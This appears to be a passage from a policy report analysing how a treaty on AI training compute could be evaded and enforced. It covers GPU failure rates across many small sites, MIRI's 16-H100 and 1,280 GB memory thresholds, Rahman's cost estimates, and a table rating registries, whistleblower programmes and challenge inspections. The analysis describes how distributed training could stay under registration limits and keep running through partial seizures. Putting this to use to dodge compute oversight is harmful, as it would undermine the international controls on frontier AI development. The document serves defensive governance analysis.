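A site that loses one GPU may be useless to the run, because a model that fills the memory of 16 H100s doesn't fit on 15. The owner could train a smaller model to leave room for two dead GPUs per site, which lowers the limit from 80 to 70 billion parameters. About 94% of sites would then still work after two years if 3% of GPUs fail each year, or 46% if 9% do. After a failure, the software would also have to divide the work among 14 or 15 GPUs instead of 16.

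If a single cluster loses 9% of its GPUs a year, swapping parts keeps it at 83% of its size after two years, because technicians only have to carry a GPU across the room. With many small sites, they would have to drive it to another building. About four GPUs would fail every day in the first year at the 9% rate, or one or two a day at 3%, and each failure would require a replacement part and a technician's visit.

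Other faults need visits too. The 2,048 servers would stop about 2,800 times a year at the Llama rate. If a restart cleared 73% of these stops, as at Alibaba, about 770 would need a visit, some of them caused by the same dead GPUs. Five technicians could probably handle the work if the sites were close together, so labour alone wouldn't make the plan fail. But outsiders would see people and parts arriving at the sites throughout the two years, and the technicians would know where many of the sites are.

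### The registration threshold and its memory limit

The treaty's threshold of 16 H100s can apply to chips at several sites combined. Under MIRI's definition, an owner must count chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work on the same job. One training run across 1,024 sites would therefore break the rules even if no site had more than 16 H100s. This would be hard to prove because an inspector who found one site would see only a set of chips that its owner is allowed to keep.

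In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB of HBM, the amount in 16 H100s, to its original threshold, which counted only computing power. The new limit reduces the largest set of chips that can go unregistered from 50 to 16 for 80 GB A100s, and from 16 to nine for H200s.

MIRI says that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also finds that a model of the same quality would need five times as many sites, but it estimates that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost only roughly 50% more. The two cost figures may refer to different training runs. Both papers' estimates come from the same simulator, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

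The amendment doesn't change the running example, because 16 H100s are exactly at both limits. The cost estimates also assume that a developer can buy whichever chips best suit the rules, whereas an owner of smuggled chips has to use what arrived.

Rahman expects the memory limit to burden few legitimate users, since workstations and ordinary eight-GPU servers fall below it. A server with eight H100s does, at 640 GB, but one with eight B200s has about 1,500 GB and would need registration. The treaty would cover more laboratories as they replace their older servers.

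### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

Rahman rates four measures as worth adopting, based on his own judgement rather than trials. He also works for the organisation that drafted the treaty.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
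| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

A registry records who owns each chip and every transfer or disposal. It works well against scattered training in general, because scattered training wastes so much arithmetic that it needs more chips than a cluster would. But smuggled H100s are already missing from the official records, and they can't report their location. MIRI expects the treaty's first step, in which governments locate and consolidate existing chips, to leave few unaccounted for. If a stockpile escaped this step, a registry could show how many chips were missing but not where they were.

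Whistleblowers are more useful here because they need no new hardware. Rahman proposes a whistleblower programme for illegal training runs, modelled on the American one for securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed a bill to apply the same idea to chip smuggling.

Spreading the chips across many sites makes it much more likely that someone will report the operation. Suppose each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a technician, landlord or neighbour reports it. Over two years, the chance that somebody reports at least one of 1,024 sites is 1 − 0.999^2,048, or 87%. A single cluster would have more staff in one place, but its owner could choose a small, trusted team and watch them closely. MIRI refers to tens of thousands of sites, which is more than Rahman's scenarios need, but its argument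 doesn't depend on that number.

A report of one site helps only if it leads inspectors to the others. Challenge inspections, which foreign inspectors can demand at short notice, could uncover evidence at one site that identifies more. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites together, because a training run that can continue when some sites fail can also continue when some are seized. If inspectors closed 100 of the 1,024 sites one by one, the other 924 would continue training.

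MIRI concludes that these measures together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. This is reasonable for a private owner in a country that enforces the treaty, but less convincing for a government that breaks the treaty itself, because informants there would risk far more and inspectors would depend on that government's cooperation. Rahman accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state, and relies on combining the measures with ordinary intelligence work.
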